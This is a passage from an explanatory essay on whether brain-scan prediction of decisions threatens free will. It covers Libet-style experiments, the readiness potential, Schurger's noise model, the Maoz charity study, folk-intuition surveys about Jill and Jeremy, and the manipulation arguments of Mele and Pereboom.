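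The computer could even help her, because the engineer can run the simulation again after changing it so that the simulated donor has just read that the hunger charity's treasurer stole last year's gifts. If the screen now shows "right", that is evidence that you respond to reasons. A simulation of the hand-washer would show her still washing when her daughter needs a lift. To set up these runs, though, the engineer would have to know which pattern of firing amounts to believing that the treasurer is a thief. The shortcut doesn't require this knowledge, because the engineer can update every neuron without knowing what any of them has to do with charities.

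These extra runs would not satisfy an incompatibilist. Each starts from a brain slightly different from yours, and if determinism is true, every accurate run that starts from your actual brain in the same quiet room will end with "left".

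## Brain scans that predict a button press

Several laboratories have predicted key presses from patterns in brain activity alone, without a model of every neuron. Many people conclude that the brain decides before the person does, but that argument began with an experiment that didn't predict anything.

### Libet's clock

In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked five volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage over the brain's motor areas. When Libet averaged the recordings of about 40 movements, the drift began roughly 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the volunteers reported feeling the urge only about 200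 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such an action unconsciously.

Libet did not try to predict individual movements, so his experiment did not measure predictive accuracy. The order of events he reported has mostly held up. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) pooled the later experiments and found a similar pattern, but only six studies provided data on the gap between the brain activity and the reported urge, and the estimate of that gap was very uncertain.

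The gap also depends on how researchers measure the urge. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (2016) reports two measurements on the same 12 people. With Libet's clock, they placed their intention 0.15 seconds before the movement on average. In the other task, a tone sounded at unpredictable moments, and they had to cancel the movement if they were already intending to make it. This method put the intention 2.2 seconds before the movement. The readiness potential began 1.5 seconds before the movement in both tasks, give or take a tenth of a second. So the clock method placed awareness long after the start of the readiness potential, while the tone method placed it before. Perhaps a tone makes people notice a vague plan they would otherwise overlook.

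### From the scanner to single neurons

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used brain scans to predict which button people would press. About a dozen people lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. To time their decisions, they watched a stream of letters and reported which one was on the screen when they decided (*Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, 2021). According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013), the researchers could predict the button up to seven seconds before the reported decision with 55–60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The earliest signal came from the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead. Bode, He and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the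 Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011).

*Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) outlines a later study by Soon's group, from 2013, in which fewer than twenty people chose whether to add or subtract numbers. The scans predicted the operation about four seconds before the reported decision, with just under 60% accuracy.

Some of this early signal may be left over from the previous choice. People who try to press buttons spontaneously fall into habits, such as switching sides too often. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska gave a similar computer program only people's earlier presses, and it predicted the next press about as well as the program that used brain scans.

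Recordings from single neurons gave much higher accuracy. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 1,019 neurons in 12 people with epilepsy, who had electrodes deep in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The patients did Libet's task with a key press. Of the 760 neurons in the middle of the frontal lobe, 128 changed their firing rate shortly before the time at which patients said they felt the urge to press. One went from 4 spikes a second to 12, starting about 0.7 seconds before that time. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, a program could recognise with more than 80% accuracy that a decision was 0.7 seconds away.

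Fried and colleagues pooled neurons from different people and treated them as one brain, because no patient had 256 such electrodes in place. In a single session with 37 neurons, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge.

The 80% figure also measures only how well the program distinguished activity near the urge from activity a second or two earlier, in trials that all ended in a press. It doesn't show that the program could tell left from right, or that it could monitor someone and predict when a press was coming. Suppose you press a key once every twenty seconds, and a detector is right 80% of the time about whether a press will come in the next second. Over twenty seconds it will correctly predict the press 0.8 times on average and give 3.8 false alarms in the other nineteen seconds, so more than four in five of its warnings will be wrong.

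Three patients also chose which hand to use. The researchers predicted the hand with accuracy well above chance, though they had data from only 83 neurons.

In 2012 Uri Maoz and colleagues predicted choices in real time, in *Predicting action content on-line and in real time before action onset*. Epilepsy patients played a game in which they raised one hand at a signal and won money if their opponent had raised the other. Half a second before the signal, the researchers' system predicted the correct hand in 68% of trials with two patients. When they tested a better version on stored recordings from seven patients, it was right in 83% of trials, and in 92% when it skipped the 30% of trials with the least clear signals.

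### Accuracy in bits

An accuracy of 60% sounds as if the scanner had found out more than half of what there was to know. In fact it had found out very little, because guessing already gives 50%. Information theory offers a better scale. A bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the two buttons are equally likely and the forecast is correct with probability p whichever button the person presses, the forecast provides

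1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When two buttons are equally likely to be pressed, a prediction with accuracy p = 0.6 provides 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits of information about the choice. At p = 0.8, it provides 1 − 0.258 − 0.464, or about 0.28 bits. A random guess provides 0 bits, and a perfect prediction provides 1.

| Basis of the forecast | What it tells apart | Correct | Bits |
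|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen, up to 7 seconds before the reported decision | Left or right button | 60% | 0.03 |
| Electrodes in two patients, in real time | Left or right hand | 68% | 0.10 |
| 256 pooled neurons, 0.7 seconds before the reported urge | Close to the urge or earlier | 80% | 0.28 |
| Electrodes in seven patients, analysed afterwards | Left or right hand | 83% | 0.34 |
| The volunteers' own ratings of the charities | Which charity gets $1,000 | 91% | 0.56 |

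The last row comes from the deliberate choices in the charity experiment, which researchers predicted using only a questionnaire. The comparison is unfair because a questionnaire is useless when people have no preference. But when people did have reasons, asking about them beforehand gave researchers about twenty times as much information as a brain scan seven seconds before the press did in the button task.

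If a scanner correctly predicts 60 out of 100 button presses, the brain may or may not have "already decided" when the forecast is made. It might have settled 20 of the choices and left 80 open, with the scanner guessing half of those 80 correctly by luck. It might lean slightly towards one button every time, making that button 60% likely. Or it might have settled all 100 choices, with the scanner picking up only a faint trace of them. The last possibility is serious because fMRI blurs together huge numbers of neurons and several seconds of activity.

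So low accuracy neither refutes nor supports the claim that the brain has already decided. Supporting that claim would require evidence that nothing can overturn the early activity once it has begun.

### Calling off a movement

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues looked for such evidence in 2016, using a game that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes. Ten people sat facing a light, with a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing the button with a foot while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise an approaching movement, and in the later stages the program turned the light red whenever it detected one.

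People beat the random light in about two in three trials, but beat the program in only one in three.

They could still change their minds. When the light turned red more than about 0.2 seconds before their muscles became active, they hardly ever moved, although the readiness potential had begun over a second before. When it turned red later, they couldn't help starting to move, but they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. The 12 people in the study with the clock and the tones had a similar point of no return, a quarter of a second before the movement.

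A person who stays still after a red light might never have been about to move, which would make the prediction a false alarm. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In 40% of the later trials, the program recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of those predictions came more than 0.2 seconds before an actual movement, so the program could detect movements that early. The researchers also found a separate sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms, when people stayed still after the program predicted a movement, but not when the light had turned red at random. At least some of these people had probably been getting ready to move and then stopped.

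The red light gave participants a reason not to press, and they acted on it even after the start of the brain activity that supposedly showed their decision. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the process was still reactive to reasons. Nobody could react in the last fifth of a second before the movement, but that threatens freedom no more than being unable to call back a ball you have just thrown.

### How random activity can look like an early decision

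In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed an explanation for how the voltage could start to drift a second before the movement even if the brain hasn't yet decided. In their model, activity in the motor areas rises and falls partly at random, and a movement follows when the activity crosses a threshold. The request to move at some point supplies a weak, constant push, I. A leak pulls the activity down, more strongly the higher it gets. In each short time step Δt, the activity x changes by (I − kx)Δt plus a random amount, where k is the strength of the leak.

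You can get a similar effect with a coin. Start a counter at 0 and toss a fair coin repeatedly. Add 1 for heads and subtract 1 for tails, but never let the counter go below 0. When it reaches 4, press a key and start again. After thousands of presses, line up the records of the counter so that they all end at the press, and average them.

| Tosses before the press | Average reading |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
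| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 |

The average climbs over the four tosses before a press because you picked out the stretches that ended in a press, not because anything had begun to prepare the press. The coin was fair throughout, and no press was certain until the last toss. The counter is always at 2 two tosses before a press, but it reaches 2 four times for every press on average, and only one of those four leads to a press two tosses later. If you read the counter at random moments instead, the average is 1 and there is no climb.

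Researchers obtain the readiness potential by aligning recordings to the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. This usually leaves out times when the activity drifted upwards but no movement followed. On Schurger's account, the decision comes when the activity crosses a threshold, about 0.15 seconds before the movement. That is close to when Libet's volunteers said they felt the urge to move.

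*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a second experiment, in which Schurger's group tested a prediction of the model. People sometimes heard a sound that was their signal to press the button immediately. According to the model, they should respond faster if their brain activity happened to be near the threshold at that moment. The fastest responses did follow a slow drift that had begun well before the sound, although nobody knew when it would come.

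In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) later made the random input more realistic. Random activity in the brain tends to resemble what it was a moment earlier, unlike coin tosses, which are independent of one another.

The build-up may not be entirely random. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a long wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain recordings became more alike from one trial to the next as a skip approached, especially when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests some consistent preparation. According to *Probing for intentions* (2025), the meaning of the readiness potential is still contested.

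The most direct way to test for an early commitment is to include trials in which nobody moves. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed 15 people a slideshow of landscapes. In some trials the participants pressed a key to see the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar wait. On average, the voltage began to drift about a second before a key press. But a program that compared the two kinds of trial could not reliably detect an upcoming press until about 0.1 seconds before it.

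The researchers then gave the program the task Fried and colleagues had used, which was to distinguish activity just before the press from activity earlier in the same trial. It now seemed to succeed one to two seconds sooner. It also seemed to succeed early when given simulated noise with no sign of an approaching movement. Some of the 80% accuracy from single neurons may therefore come from the method, although scalp recordings can't show how much.

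Reviewers of the slideshow study pointed out that failing to detect early signals in 15 people doesn't prove there were none. The program did slightly better than chance before the last tenth of a second, and a larger study might show that this effect was real. They also noted that the experiment compares moving with not moving, which isn't quite the same as comparing intending with not intending. The study is strong evidence against reading the start of the drift as a decision, but weaker evidence for any exact time of the decision.

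### When the choice matters

None of Libet's volunteers had a reason to flex a wrist now rather than a second later. Participants also had no reason to choose left over right in the scanner experiments, or even in the hand-raising game, where the best strategy was to be unpredictable. Maoz and colleagues designed their charity experiment to find out whether the readiness potential also appears when people choose for reasons.

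Each volunteer made 360 choices in blocks of nine. The choices were deliberate in half the blocks and arbitrary in the other half. The screens and key presses were otherwise alike, and surprise memory questions made sure that people read the charities' causes in both kinds of block. Volunteers pressed a key as soon as they had decided. They didn't have to watch a clock, because clock-watching can change the readiness potential.

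The usual drift appeared at the electrode on top of the head before arbitrary presses, but was absent or much weaker before deliberate ones. Over the last second before a press, the voltage fell about seven times as steeply for arbitrary choices as for deliberate ones. The fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 18 volunteers for arbitrary choices and in 5 of them for deliberate ones.

The evidence that arbitrary choices have a readiness potential is far stronger than the evidence that deliberate choices lack one. In one analysis, the arbitrary recordings were about 50,000 times more likely if there was a readiness potential than if there wasn't. The deliberate recordings were only about three times more likely if there wasn't one. An earlier analysis of the deliberate recordings, with a different baseline, was inconclusive. The safer conclusion is that the signal shrinks greatly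 for deliberate choices rather than vanishing.

Deliberate choices also took longer, averaging 2.3 seconds compared with 1.0 for arbitrary ones, which might have blurred the signal. Maoz and colleagues checked this by comparing each volunteer's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. The difference in the readiness potential remained, even though the average times were only 0.23 seconds apart. A later signal that reflects preparation of the left or right hand was the same for both kinds of choice, so the volunteers were preparing to move in both.

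In the deliberate blocks, the volunteers took 2.5 seconds to choose when their ratings of the two charities were close and 2.1 seconds when they were far apart. This suggests that they were really deciding. If they had only been reacting to a favourite charity's name, they should have been equally fast whichever two charities appeared.

Maoz and colleagues explain the result by extending Schurger's model. They suppose that two processes run side by side, one reflecting how much the person values each charity and the other reflecting random activity in the supplementary motor area, beneath the electrode. When the choice is arbitrary, the random process triggers the press, so averaging backwards produces a climb. When the choice is deliberate, the values trigger the press, and the random process could be at any level at that moment, as if one read the coin counter at random times. The model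 matched the volunteers' choices and response times well, and it produced almost no drift for deliberate choices. But the researchers built in the assumption that values alone trigger deliberate presses, so the match shows only that their explanation could be right.

This result means we can't simply generalize from Libet's wrist movements to the choices for which we praise and blame people. If the readiness potential hardly appears before a considered donation, it can't be the brain's unconscious decision to make that donation. Some brain activity must still come before a deliberate choice, and Maoz and colleagues say that denying this would imply dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. A compatibilist can accept that such activity comes first. If your concern for hungry people causes your donation, then brain activity that reflects this concern should precede it, and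 a good enough scanner should be able to detect it and predict the donation.

### What would count against reasons as causes

A brain signal that comes before you are aware of deciding can still come after your reasons for the choice. The volunteers rated the charities before they made any choices, and you may have cared about hunger for years. So if a scanner predicted your donation seven seconds ahead, it might be detecting the influence of your reasons.

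A scanner might also predict your action without revealing your reasons. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (2023) describes an fMRI study in which a program learned to recognise what people intended to do when they had one reason for doing it. The program still worked when they had a different reason, but it failed when the situation changed. A neuroscientist using such a scanner could learn that you will press the left key, but not whether you care about hunger or want to impress her. The scanner's failure to detect your reasons wouldn't show that they had no effect.

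An experiment would count against reasons as causes only if it showed that changing people's reasons doesn't change their choices. Suppose researchers scan donors and wait until the signal predicts a gift to hunger relief. In a random half of these trials, they tell the donor that the charity's treasurer stole last year's gifts, and they allow enough time for the donor to absorb the news. In the notation for interventions used with the dominoes, they would compare P(hunger relief | signal, do(news)) with P(hunger relief | signal, do(no news)).

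If the two were equal, and donors who believed and cared about the news still gave to hunger relief and said they were following their reasons, those reasons would seem to have been made up afterwards. The result would have to hold for many kinds of reasons and for choices people cared about. If donors switched to cancer research, the signal would be at most one stage in a process that could still respond to reasons. In the red-light game, a simple version of this experiment, players changed what they were about to do.

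Even if donors switched, someone who thinks a free choice must begin in consciousness could still object, because a reason might change a choice without the person's awareness. Maoz and colleagues say their results are not positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones. This matters more to Tononi and colleagues, who think the conscious decision itself must be the cause, than to Fischer and Ravizza, who ask whether the process that produced the choice responds to reasons.

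## A voter whose brain is scanned: prediction compared with manipulation

No laboratory can predict everything a person will decide. Sam Harris imagined a scanner that could, and he thought it would show that the feeling of freedom is an illusion, because someone else could report what you were about to think and do. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, told ordinary readers a story about a woman wearing such a scanner, and most of them said that she was free.

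### Jill's month in the scanner

In the story, a woman called Jill wears a lightweight cap for a month. The cap detects all her brain activity, which neuroscientists use to predict every decision she makes, with 100% accuracy, before she is aware of it. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does. Occasionally she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. In this version, the scientists cannot change anything in her brain. In another version they can, and they make her vote for Black for Governor without her noticing.

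Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports the responses of 122 Georgia State University students who read the version without interference. Of these students, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if the scanner existed. Another 166 people read a version in which the scientists altered her vote, and 80% said she lacked free will when this happened.

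Readers also judged a case in which the scientists could have altered Jill's vote but didn't. Here 74% called her vote free, 17 percentage points fewer than when the scientists had no power to interfere. Frankfurt's argument relies on the idea that an intervener who never acts makes no difference to responsibility. Most readers seem to agree with him, though slightly fewer than one might expect.

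Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter ran three experiments. The first compared scanner stories with and without interference. The second put more emphasis on the idea that the mind is physical, and the third replaced the scanner with mind-readers, which suggests that the mind is not physical. The pattern of answers was similar in all three. Nahmias (2015) says in *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will* that at least three-quarters of participants thought Jill had free will even though the scientists predicted her decisions. Most denied it only when the scientists could also alter her brain activity.

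In the study that Nahmias and Thompson describe, 80% of readers said that such technology was possible, which makes it less likely that they called Jill free because they dismissed the scanner as science fiction. Most of the others mentioned the complexity of the brain, the cost, or moral and legal objections to building the scanner. Nobody said that it would fail because people have souls.

### Why interference bothers people

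Nahmias and his colleagues think people object to bypassing, which happens when something produces an act without involving the person's own beliefs, desires and reasons. Of the students who read that the scientists could only predict, 15.5% agreed that the technology would mean people's reasons had no effect on what they did. Of those who read that the scientists altered Jill's vote, 59% said her reasons had no effect on it. Among the students who read only about prediction, those who thought the scanner showed that mental states had no effect were also more likely to deny free will and responsibility. The correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect.

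These answers fit Hume and Mill's argument from reasons. If Jill had come to prefer Black, her brain activity would have been different, the scientists would have predicted a vote for Black, and she would have cast one. When the scientists alter her vote, it depends on what they want rather than on what she prefers.

The explanation also fits a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, in which readers were given stories about people whose actions were fully determined by earlier events. Readers were more likely to call these people free when the story traced their actions to thoughts, desires and plans than when it traced them to chemical reactions and neural processes. The stories were equally deterministic, but the neural one left out reasons, so readers could easily assume that reasons had no effect on what the people did. Someone who watches an engineer simulate a brain neuron by neuron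 could make the same assumption.

In *Free Will and the Scientific Vision*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gives a different account of what people believe. He compares the ordinary idea of the mind to a royal court. Desires and beliefs advise the self as ministers advise a king or queen, but the self makes the decision, and nothing causes that decision. If people think this way, they may call Jill free because they assume that a self outside the causal order is still choosing.

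Nahmias and Thompson reply that most people have no settled theory about what makes choices possible. They point out that people who learn that solid objects are mostly empty space do not say that solidity is an illusion. Many people evidently believe in something like a soul without thinking that freedom depends on it. In a survey of 330 Americans, 82% agreed that each person has a "non-physical essence", but only 30% agreed that people would lack free will if they turned out not to have souls.

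### Whether readers accepted the premise

People often add things to a story without noticing. In a 1996 experiment, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil played people a story in which God responds to two prayers. Listeners later recalled that God had finished with one prayer before turning to the other. The story had not said so, and the same people said elsewhere in the study that God could do two things at once. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that readers were changing Jill's story similarly, by assuming that her vote could still go either way after the scientists had predicted it.

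Rose and colleagues gave the original stories to new readers online and analysed 102 sets of answers. Of the people who read the prediction story, 94% said that Jill chose freely, compared with none of those who read the alteration story. The researchers then looked at what these two groups thought Jill could have done.

| Question | "Yes" among those who called the predicted vote free | "Yes" among those who called the altered vote unfree |
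|---|---|---|
| After the brain activity occurred, could Jill have voted for someone else? | 69% | 12% |
| When she became aware of how she was going to vote, could she have voted for someone else? | 81% | 26% |
| At that point, could she have changed her mind and voted for someone else? | 84% | 21% |

Rose and colleagues call it intrusion when a reader's own beliefs replace something the story says. They argue that if the scanner is never wrong, Jill can't vote for anyone but the predicted candidate once the predictive brain activity has occurred. Yet 60% of those who called her predicted vote free answered "yes" to all three questions. These readers may think Jill is free because her vote was still open, which is what an incompatibilist would say.

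On the first question, 31% of those who called the predicted vote free said that Jill could not have voted for someone else. These readers, about 29% of everyone who read the prediction story, most clearly accepted the premise and still called her free. They are far fewer than the 94% who called the vote free.

A later experiment complicates these findings. Jill now only had to press a button with her left or right hand, and scientists predicted that she would use her left. Of those who read the prediction story, 97% called her choice free, but only 24% of that group said that she could have used her right hand after the brain activity had occurred. So about 74% of all the readers called the choice free while accepting that it was too late for her to do otherwise.

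But 62% of those who called the choice free also said that Jill could have changed her mind when she became aware of her decision, which was after the brain activity. So at least 38% of them must have said that she could not have used her right hand at the earlier moment but could have changed her mind and used it at the later one. Both answers can't be true if "could" means the same thing each time. Perhaps some readers thought the question about changing her mind was about an ability that Jill generally has and would use if she wanted to. In the voting story she sometimes changes her mind, and the scientists predict it.

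Rose and colleagues considered a similar objection and gave 68 new readers a stricter test, asking whether they agreed that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the right hand. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 5.2 for the prediction story and 3.1 for the alteration story. This result is much harder to explain by saying that readers were thinking of different circumstances. Many people do seem to think Jill could choose differently even when the story rules that out.

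Rose and colleagues also argue that people first judge Jill to be free, and that this judgement leads them to misrepresent the story. Their statistical models fit this order better than the reverse. But each person gave all their answers in one short questionnaire, so the better fit is weak evidence about which belief produced the other.

### Jeremy and the supercomputer

An earlier story involved prediction on a much larger scale. In it, a supercomputer in the next century can work out everything that will happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it calculates that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Nahmias, Morris, Nadelhoffer and Turner published the original results in 2005, and *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?* (Figdor and Phelan, 2015) reports them. In the study, 76%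 of participants said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% of a separate group said he was morally blameworthy.

Thomas Nadelhoffer, who helped write the original study, later joined Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols to check it. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), they analysed answers from 1,296 Americans. Some read about the supercomputer, and others read about a universe that restarts repeatedly from the same conditions and always unfolds the same way. In some versions Jeremy robbed a bank, in others he saved a child from a fire, and in others a robot took his place.

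Almost everyone could repeat the story's account of determinism, and Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded the 88 people who could not. The rest rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the story described, and only 0 was consistent with the story. Half of those who read about a particular person or robot chose a higher number. Among people who chose 0 and had read about a human being, only 39% said he acted freely.

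This is the strongest evidence against the claim that most people are natural compatibilists. It shows that asking people to repeat the premise doesn't establish that they accept it. Even so, 39% is not a reliable estimate of how many people would call Jeremy free if they all accepted determinism. The people who chose 0 may differ in other ways from those who didn't. For example, someone who already thinks that a determined person can't be free may find 0 the natural answer. The threshold is also strict, because someone who set the slider to 1 counts as having rejected determinism, though they may only have been thinking that computers make mistakes. Nadelhoffer and colleagues themselves suggest that perfect prediction is a poor way to convey determinism, since people are used to reliable forecasts going wrong.

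A compatibilist could also reply that readers who said Jeremy might act differently meant that he would have acted differently if his thoughts or wishes had been different. Nadelhoffer and colleagues think this is unlikely, especially for the slider. They add that a robot would have acted differently if the past had been different, yet readers were less likely to say that the robot had a chance of doing something else. But compatibilists usually mean a narrower ability, the ability to act differently if one sees a reason to, and readers may doubt that robots have it.

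Researchers have also asked people what they mean by "could have chosen otherwise". In a 2004 survey, 62% said that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind, while 35% said that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves object in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* that people answer such surveys about the world they think they live in, which most of them take to be undetermined. When the researchers' own stories stated explicitly that a determined person could have acted differently only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, people's answers were mostly incompatibilist.

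Knobe describes work in which he and Shaun Nichols asked people about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and Universe B, where they completely cause almost everything except human decisions. Over 90% said that our own universe is more like B. When asked about a man in Universe A who murders his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72% held him fully responsible. But when asked about people in Universe A in general, 84% said that no one there could be fully responsible, according to Nadelhoffer and colleagues.

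In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that most people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia also thought our universe is more like B. This is good evidence that the belief in undetermined choices isn't limited to one culture, but it doesn't show that people there think freedom depends on it. You may think your choice of charity was undetermined and still call it free for some other reason.

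### A man designed to steal a wallet

In the scanner experiments, Jill still acts on her own reasons when her choice is only predicted, but interference overrides those reasons. Alfred Mele devised a story in which someone uses prediction to control a person *through* his reasons. Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* gives the following version.

Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain wallet to disappear thirty years from now. She works out from the state of the universe and its laws that a fertilised egg made of particular atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who steals the wallet. She puts the egg together and leaves it to develop. Thirty years later, the man, Ernie, is mentally healthy, has excellent self-control and thinks clearly. He considers whether to take the wallet, concludes that taking it would be best, and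 does so. Bernie, who began life in the ordinary way, goes through the same deliberation and also steals a wallet.

Mele's zygote argument (a zygote is a fertilised egg) has two premises.

1. Ernie does not take the wallet freely, because Diana designed him to take it.
2. If determinism is true, no difference between Ernie and Bernie matters to whether they act freely.
3. So, if determinism is true, Bernie does not take the wallet freely either.

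Nothing about Bernie is special, so the conclusion applies to everyone in a deterministic world. A compatibilist can say that altering Jill's vote bypassed her reasons, but can't say that Diana bypassed Ernie's.

| Person | Did anyone predict the act? | Did anyone else choose it? | Would different reasons have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill, with prediction only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jill, with her vote altered | Yes | Yes | No |
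| Ernie | Yes | Yes | Yes, once Diana had made the egg |
| Bernie | No | No | Yes |

The last column separates the two versions of Jill, which gives a compatibilist a principled reason to treat prediction differently from interference. But it also groups Ernie with Bernie and with the Jill whose choice the scientists only predict, so if Ernie is unfree, something other than bypassing must explain why.

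Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion as Mele's argument in smaller steps, through four cases in which Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly just before he decides. In Case 2, they program him at the start of his life to reason that way decades later. In Case 3, his family and community train him to be selfish while he is too young to resist. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom stipulates that in every case Plum acts on his own desires and could respond to different reasons, as compatibilists require.

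Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in Case 1 and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He says the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases. If so, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose acts are determined.

### Saying that Ernie is free

A compatibilist can deny that Ernie is unfree. Ernie can think as clearly as Bernie and resist temptation equally well. If a policeman had been standing nearby, Ernie would have left the wallet alone. On this view, Diana's plan explains how Ernie came to exist with his character, but Ernie himself takes the wallet. We can blame Diana for planning the theft and Ernie for committing it.

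The same reply applies to Pereboom's cases taken in reverse order. Most people would hold the ordinary Plum of Case 4 responsible. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, he is also responsible in Cases 3, 2 and 1. Pereboom needs a reason to trust our judgement about Case 1 more than the one about Case 4. An incompatibilist can answer that we may blame the ordinary Plum only because we haven't thought about the causes of his actions, and that Case 1 makes such causes visible.

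Case 1 is hard for most compatibilists to accept. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1. The programmed Plum of Case 2 could have grown up with his way of deciding and made it his own, but in Case 1 the scientists interfere just before he decides, so he has no chance to do this.

This is a reasonable place to draw a line, but the line isn't sharp. The scientists might intervene once a year, or only on Plum's eighteenth birthday, so Fischer would have to say how long Plum must live with a change before it becomes part of his own mechanism. A similar question arises about ordinary changes of character, such as those that follow a head injury or a religious conversion, so the difficulty isn't limited to the four cases.

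### Looking for a difference between Ernie and Bernie

Other compatibilists agree that Ernie is unfree but say he differs from Bernie in a way that matters. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias suggested one such difference in 2017, and Torek explains it with a telephone call. Suppose Bernie's sister calls with exciting news just as he is about to notice the wallet. The call distracts him, and he never takes the wallet. If Ernie's sister had been going to call, Diana would have foreseen it and designed him to switch off his phone that morning. Ernie's theft depends more stably on Diana's intention than on his own deliberation, because her intention would have led to the theft in a wider range of circumstances. Bernie's theft has no comparable cause outside him. Deery and Nahmias propose that people are fully free and responsible for an action only if it depends most stably on something within them.

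This difference is real and captures what seems sinister about Diana, but it may not make Ernie less responsible. Torek reports Hannah Tierney and David Glick's objection that the proposal makes people compete for responsibility. When two people plan a robbery together, each can be fully to blame, and one doesn't become less guilty because the other is better at overcoming obstacles.

A second problem appears if a bolt of lightning, rather than Diana, happens to put the same atoms together. The egg grows into the same man, who has the same thoughts and takes the same wallet. If he is still unfree, Diana's intentions were not what made him so. If he is now free, a compatibilist has to explain how an event thirty years earlier could affect his freedom when nothing else about him is different. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) describes versions like this, in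 which a natural force replaces the manipulator, as the typical problem for views that trace the lack of freedom to the manipulator, and adds several new cases.

Andrei Buckareff looks for a difference in the causal process. He argues that when scientists manipulate someone directly, the scientists' agency becomes part of the process that causes the act, so that process no longer counts as an exercise of the victim's own agency. Ordinary deterministic causes don't have this effect. His argument fits Case 1 but helps less with Ernie's, because Diana finishes her work before he has any thoughts.

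### Whether Diana could make her prediction

*Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) raises a different objection, that determinism would not allow Diana to predict the theft. To be certain what Ernie will do in thirty years, Diana must know everything happening now within thirty light-years of where he will be, because a signal could leave the edge of that region today and arrive just before he sees the wallet. But nothing travels faster than light, so she would have to wait almost the full thirty years to learn everything she needs.

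They illustrate this with a row of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and then switches on a "Happy New Year" sign. Just as you push over the first domino, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches the earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. Even if every event was determined, you could not have known about the flare when you started the row. In the same way, aliens thirty light-years away might send a message as Diana makes her egg. When it arrives thirty years later, Ernie might stay at home to watch the news instead of walking past the wallet.

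This limit matters more the further ahead one predicts. The supercomputer predicts Jeremy's robbery almost 45 years in advance, so it would need information from almost 45 light-years away. An engineer predicting your donation four seconds ahead would need to know about everything within 1.2 million kilometres, roughly three times the distance to the moon. Very little out there could affect you in a quiet room during those four seconds. Deery and Nahmias accept that some predictions about the near future might succeed, so their argument gives little reason to doubt that something like Jill's scanner could predict a choice a few seconds ahead.

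An incompatibilist might reply that Diana could be lucky. She makes an egg, hopes it will grow into a thief, and nothing unforeseen prevents it. Deery and Nahmias answer that she would then no longer control what Ernie does, and that readers would have less reason to call him unfree. Pereboom disagrees, and says Plum would still seem unfree if a random force field, rather than scientists, had changed him. One could also place Diana outside the universe, where the speed of light doesn't limit her. Deery and Nahmias think this changes the subject from determinism to a supernatural being who arranges people's lives.

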